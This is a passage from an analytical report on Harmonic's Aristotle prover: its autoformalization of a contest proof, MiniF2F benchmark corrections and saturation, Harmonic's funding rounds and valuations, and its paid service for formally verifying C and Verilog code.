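*ac* + *bd* = (*b* + *d* + *a* − *c*)(*b* + *d* − *a* + *c*),

and asks for a proof that *ab* + *cd* is not prime. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose *ab* + *cd* is prime.
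2. Multiply out the given equation and rearrange it to get *b*² + *bd* + *d*² = *a*² − *ac* + *c*².
3. This implies that (*ac* + *bd*)(*b*² + *bd* + *d*²) = (*ab* + *cd*)(*ad* + *bc*), so *ac* + *bd* divides the right-hand side.
4. Since *ab* + *cd* is prime, either it divides *ac* + *bd*, or *ac* + *bd* divides *ad* + *bc*.
5. Neither is possible, because *ab* + *cd* > *ac* + *bd* > *ad* + *bc*, and a positive whole number can't divide a smaller one.

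The prompt contained the formal statement of the theorem and this whole argument in English, so Aristotle didn't have to come up with step 3, the clever part. It had to turn each step into Lean and fill in the details. It used Lean's automatic tools for the algebra, and for step 4 it used a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits.

Harmonic disclosed this by printing the prompt in full and labeling the task as autoformalizing a solution. But the same announcement said that Aristotle could take a problem in ordinary language, formalize it and solve it, and the example demonstrated neither of those abilities. It did show that Aristotle could turn a written argument into a checked one, which is useful in itself and is also what Aristotle did for Erdős Problem 728 in 2026.

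### What Harmonic disclosed later

Harmonic released its revised validation problems in July 2024 and the rest of the problems on July 12, except for three training problems whose statements it hadn't finished correcting. It published its first technical paper in October 2025, more than a year after Rute asked for one. Google DeepMind took about as long to publish AlphaProof's full method, which came out in November 2025.

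According to Harmonic's paper, Aristotle searches for a proof using a language model that suggests possible next steps in Lean and estimates how promising each unfinished proof looks. The search concentrates on the most promising steps. When a step splits the task into several parts, Aristotle tries the hardest part first, because the proof fails unless every part succeeds. To support this search, another process drafts an argument in English, breaks it into small intermediate results and translates those into Lean. If the proof still fails, the process keeps the results that were proved and proposes new ones.

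This answers Rute's general question about the method, but for the much larger system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. The main text gives no MiniF2F score and doesn't explain how the 2024 version used algebra software, how many attempts that version made or which account of the split was correct. Harmonic had also adopted a stricter standard by then. It counted a problem as solved only if Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof, except in geometry, where it used a separate solver and checked the results outside Lean. Under that rule, Aristotle's headline score in June 2024 would have been 63%.

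### Was the revised benchmark better?

Harmonic's corrections to MiniF2F have held up. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked the original benchmark by hand and found 16 statements that were unprovable as written. They corrected more than 300 statements, many of which had been easier than the contest problems they were supposed to represent. Harmonic had also noted in June 2024 that some statements were too easy because they contained only the easier half of an "if and only if" claim.

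All five provers that Ospanov and colleagues tested did worse on the corrected problems. The best, Goedel-Prover-V2, fell from 82% to 74% on the test half, even though the corrections made some impossible problems solvable. If Harmonic's corrections had a similar effect, Aristotle was tested on harder problems than the systems Harmonic compared it with.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) automatically checked several versions of MiniF2F for statements that were provably impossible, or true only because their assumptions contradicted each other. They found no proven defects among the 485 problems in Harmonic's version. Four other full versions each had between 6 and 13, including 8 in each of the two that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected. The checks can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended, so this result doesn't prove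 that all of Harmonic's translations are faithful.

A statement can easily go wrong. For example, Yury Kudryashov, another Harmonic employee, found an error in a rival version's problem involving *n* raised to the power 1/*n*. Lean treated 1/*n* as whole-number division, which discards the remainder and gives 0 whenever *n* is greater than 1. The expression therefore became *n*⁰, which is always 1, and this made the problem trivial.

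Rute was right about the confusion, though. Ammanamanchi and colleagues listed Harmonic's version of MiniF2F among five widely used ones and found that papers often don't specify which one they used. This makes their scores hard to compare.

### Where scores stand now

The best systems now solve nearly all of MiniF2F, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In July 2025 *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported 99.6% on both halves of the benchmark, or all but one of the 244 test problems. *MechMath* (2026) reported solving 242 of them. Much smaller models also do well. According to *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), four models with at most 32 billion parameters all solved the same 203 test problems, or 83%. But when the researchers altered the problems, the models failed on some whose original versions they had solved, a weakness that their high scores on the original problems did not show.

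AI systems are also nearing perfect scores on harder benchmarks. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports proofs for all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a difficult undergraduate contest, at an average cost of about $74 per problem.

Researchers have increasingly turned to the kind of test Myers recommended. In October 2026 the organizers of First Proof gave five AI systems ten research-level problems whose solutions had never been public. Jiang and colleagues report that thirty experts marked the anonymous answers and that the best system passed nine of the ten.

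## Who funded Harmonic, at what valuations, and what were they buying?

Investors put $295 million into Harmonic in three funding rounds between September 2024 and November 2025. The last round valued the company at $1.45 billion, although it had no revenue yet.

| Round | Announced | Raised | Lead investor | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | September 23, 2024 | $75 million | Sequoia Capital | $325 million | 23% |
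| Series B | July 10, 2025 | $100 million | Kleiner Perkins | $875 million | 11% |
| Series C | November 25, 2025 | $120 million | Ribbit Capital | $1.45 billion | 8% |

All three valuations come from the company and are post-money, meaning they include the new investment. Harmonic gave the $325 million figure in its Series A press release. Its Series B release says $875 million in the headline and "nearly $900 million" in the text. Tenev also gave the figure as $875 million, according to a summary of Bloomberg's story by the news site OODA Loop. The share sold is the new money divided by the valuation.

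The Information's *Sequoia Capital Has Discussed Funding AI Reasoning Startup Cofounded by Robinhood CEO* (2024) names three earlier investors: Quora's founder Adam D'Angelo, Yuri Milner of the investment firm DST Global, and Ribbit's founder Micky Malka. The $295 million excludes their money, since it is the sum of the three later rounds. The Information also reported that Harmonic might raise $50 million at a valuation of $250 million before the new money. Harmonic raised $75 million at a valuation of $325 million including the new money, so the valuation beforehand was still $250 million. Raising 50% more at the same price suggests that investors were keen.

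Harmonic's existing shares gained between 9% and 10% a month, compounded, from the Series A to the Series B and again from the Series B to the next round. The company was worth $325 million after the Series A and $775 million just before the Series B money arrived, 2.4 times as much after nine and a half months. It was worth $875 million after the Series B and $1.33 billion just before the next round's money arrived, 1.5 times as much after four and a half months.

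If Harmonic issued no other new shares, for example to employees, it sold about 38% of the company across the three rounds, and the shares that Series A investors bought for $75 million were worth about $272 million on paper by the Series C. The newest investors in a startup usually have the right to get their money back first, so the price they pay tends to overstate what the other shares are worth.

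In January 2026 Harmonic revealed that Nvidia's venture capital arm was another Series C investor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026). Nvidia's money is included in the $120 million total. Harmonic then had fewer than 30 employees, which put its valuation at more than $48 million per employee. Achim said in Reuters's *Robinhood CEO's math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion* (2025) that the company needed so much money mainly for computing power.

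Harmonic does not seem to have raised another round since. In late October 2026, Reuters still gave the November 2025 valuation in a story published by KSL, and Harmonic's own timeline lists no later funding.

With the Series A, Sequoia's Andrew Reed joined the two founders on the board. Jan Hammer of Index Ventures became a board observer, who can normally attend meetings but not vote, and Ilya Fushman of Kleiner Perkins became another after the Series B. Harmonic announced no seat for Ribbit. Going by these announcements, founders outnumber investors on the board two to one.

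### What the investors had to go on

When Sequoia invested, Harmonic's main public evidence was Aristotle's 90% score on MiniF2F, which the company cited in its funding release. A score on 48 problems could hardly justify a valuation of $325 million, so Sequoia was presumably paying for the plan and the people. It already knew the founder Vlad Tenev well. Sequoia Capital's page about him, *Vlad Tenev*, dates their partnership to 2018, through Robinhood, with Reed as the partner in charge.

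The public evidence had barely changed by the Series B. Harmonic's timeline lists no research results between June 2024 and July 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Harmonic raises $100M at nearly $900M valuation to scale AI model* (2025) still cited the year-old 90% score. Harmonic wrote that Aristotle, which was not yet public, was already helping researchers in theoretical mathematics, but named no researchers or results. Investors may well have seen more in private.

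The Series B investors put in their money before the result Aristotle is best known for. On July 28, 2025, 18 days after announcing the round, Harmonic reported that Aristotle had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had solved five of the six problems, and Lean had checked the proofs, except for the geometry, which a separate program handled.

Achim told Reuters that this result helped attract the next investors. It probably did, though Harmonic's valuation rose at about the same monthly rate before and after it. Harmonic might not have kept up that pace without the medal-level score, but two intervals are too few to tell.

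The Olympiad also weakened part of Harmonic's pitch. Earlier in July, Tenev had told Bloomberg that starting with mathematics should give the company an advantage over large language models. OpenAI and Google then reached the same level as Aristotle with language models that wrote their proofs in English. Aristotle still differed in that a machine had checked its work, and Harmonic later built its business on this kind of checking.

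At the Series C, Reuters called Harmonic "pre-revenue". Aristotle was free to use, and Achim told Reuters that Harmonic would explore commercialization in the future. The company's own announcements suggested it was further along. In July it wrote of "rapid progress towards commercializing" Aristotle, and in November it said it was "aggressively deploying" the system across industries where reliability is critical. In January 2026 Harmonic told Axios that it wasn't ready to say how or when it would charge.

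The investors were buying a chance at a much larger company. If Harmonic had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming worth $29 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing, $1.45 billion would be a fair price, ignoring the wait and any later dilution. A few years of low revenue would not show that the investors had been wrong.

### What Harmonic promised and what it sold

Harmonic named many possible uses for Aristotle while it was raising money:

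| Date | Uses Harmonic named | What people could use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Software engineering, industrial design, medical technology | No public product |
| Early July 2025 | Verified software for blockchain, finance and aerospace | No public product |
| Late July 2025 | Theoretical physics, engineering, other high-stakes work | Test version of an iPhone app |
| November 2025 | Aerospace, cars, finance | Free API |
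| January 2026 | Coding, chip design | Free API |
| October 2026 | Checking C software and Verilog chip designs | Paid service |

The first product didn't fit the promises well, since a student might want it but an aerospace company would have little use for it. It was an iPhone app that let users photograph a mathematics problem and get back a solution with its Lean code, according to The Decoder, which described Harmonic's long-term goal as taking Aristotle "beyond education". The app is not in Harmonic's current timeline of milestones.

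The API, which lets developers connect Aristotle to their own software, followed in October 2025 and suited researchers better. Harmonic wrote in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* that people were using Aristotle in cryptography, topology and scientific computing. Some were using it to find errors in proofs that language models had written.

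Harmonic turned toward software in December 2025, when it reported that Aristotle had scored 96.8% on VERINA, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta for writing code that a computer can verify. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* links the score to the founders' early hypothesis that mathematical skill would carry over to other fields. The score is only modest support for that hypothesis, and little evidence about physics or medicine, because verifying software is very close to what Aristotle already did. On Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2024, Tenev had described software verification as proving that a program has certain properties.

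The paid service, which arrived on October 27, 2026, works like this, according to Harmonic's product page:

1. A compiler translates the customer's C or Verilog code into Lean.
2. The customer states what must be true of the code, either as assertions in the code itself or in plain English, which Aristotle turns into a Lean theorem.
3. Aristotle searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step.
4. Each property comes back as proved, with the assumptions behind the proof; as refuted, with an example that makes the code fail; or as unresolved.

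Harmonic illustrates the service with Heartbleed, a bug that researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, software that protected much of the web. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. A single request with a false length disproves the property "The response is never longer than the request" for this program.

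In 2024, Achim promised only that an answer is reliable *if* the system gives one. The "unresolved" label is a good feature because it shows customers which properties the system has no answer for.

Customers, unlike mathematicians, also have to trust the compiler that translates C or Verilog code for Lean. Lean checks the translated program, so if the compiler misrepresents how the original code behaves, the proof may not hold for that code. Harmonic says the compiler is deterministic and contains no AI, which makes its output predictable, but it could still make the same mistake every time. Someone also has to decide which properties matter. Harmonic's earlier *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* lists code generation "that doesn't require human verification" among Aristotle's uses, which goes further than the service the company later sold.

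Harmonic has kept its promise about software, and it moved into chip design nine months after raising the idea with Axios. The service could also be useful in aerospace, where a lot of software is written in C, but the product page lists no aerospace or financial customers. By 2025, Harmonic had already stopped mentioning medical technology and industrial design in its funding announcements.

### What the first customers report

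The evidence that the service works comes from Harmonic and its early users. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at the chip company Tensordyne, says on Harmonic's product page that Aristotle is "nearly fire-and-forget" and lets engineers check designs that would be unthinkable to check with traditional tools. Harmonic says it found bugs at Tensordyne that were 110,000 clock cycles deep. Such bugs appear only after the chip's clock has ticked 110,000 times in the right circumstances, so engineers can easily miss them in simulation.

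Harmonic also reports a version of LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers, that runs 31–38% faster and still meets the same specification. If this holds up more widely, it could be a strong selling point, because programmers are often reluctant to rewrite working code for speed for fear of breaking it, and a proof removes much of that risk.

The most detailed account comes from DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) attributes it to a workshop abstract by authors affiliated with General Atomics. They say Aristotle found several rare errors in Verilog code the facility already used to take measurements, and that finding them by hand could have taken days.

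In a separate exercise, they gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, it recreated an algorithm in C, wrote a Verilog version for faster hardware, and proved that the two versions give bit-for-bit identical results. Reuters described this as rebuilding part of the facility's reactor-control software, which is accurate but suggests more than one algorithm.

The proof of equivalence is useful because translating software into hardware by hand is error-prone. But Aristotle wrote both versions, so if it had misread a formula in the paper, both could have contained the same error and still been proved equivalent. The assurance that the algorithm is the right one comes from Mitchell Clark of DIII-D, who says on Harmonic's page that Aristotle reproduced an algorithm from the facility's own control system.

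Harmonic charges by usage, without licenses, and offers separate terms to large companies. EconoTimes reported that Harmonic did not disclose a price. The company has not published revenue figures either.

### From superintelligence to "Code, proven correct"

Harmonic's description of itself changed along with its product. In September 2024, Harmonic wrote that it had set out on "a big mission: to create mathematical superintelligence". By December 2025, it said instead that its charter since the beginning had been to build the world's most advanced "mathematical reasoning engine". In late 2026, Harmonic had also dropped "mathematical" from the headline. Its About page promises the most advanced "reasoning engine", and its product page opens with "Code, proven correct".

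This changed Harmonic's emphasis more than its plan. Software engineering was the first use the company named in its Series A release, and both founders had discussed it at length on Sequoia's podcast. Tenev predicted on the podcast that most new software would be provably correct within five to ten years, because AI would make verification cheap. In 2026, the company explained the change by saying that AI now writes more code than people can review. Harmonic also had an obvious commercial motive, since companies that make chips or critical software have much larger budgets than mathematicians. It had also become much harder for Harmonic to claim to lead in mathematics, because OpenAI and Google had matched Aristotle at the 2025 Olympiad and OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

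Harmonic has kept the old goal. In January 2026 it announced sponsorships for mathematicians "to accelerate mathematical superintelligence", and in October Reuters reported that it was still developing this, describing it as a reasoning-focused AI system "aimed at reducing hallucinations and factual errors". That description covers the reliability Harmonic now sells but leaves out the superhuman ability the term originally implied.
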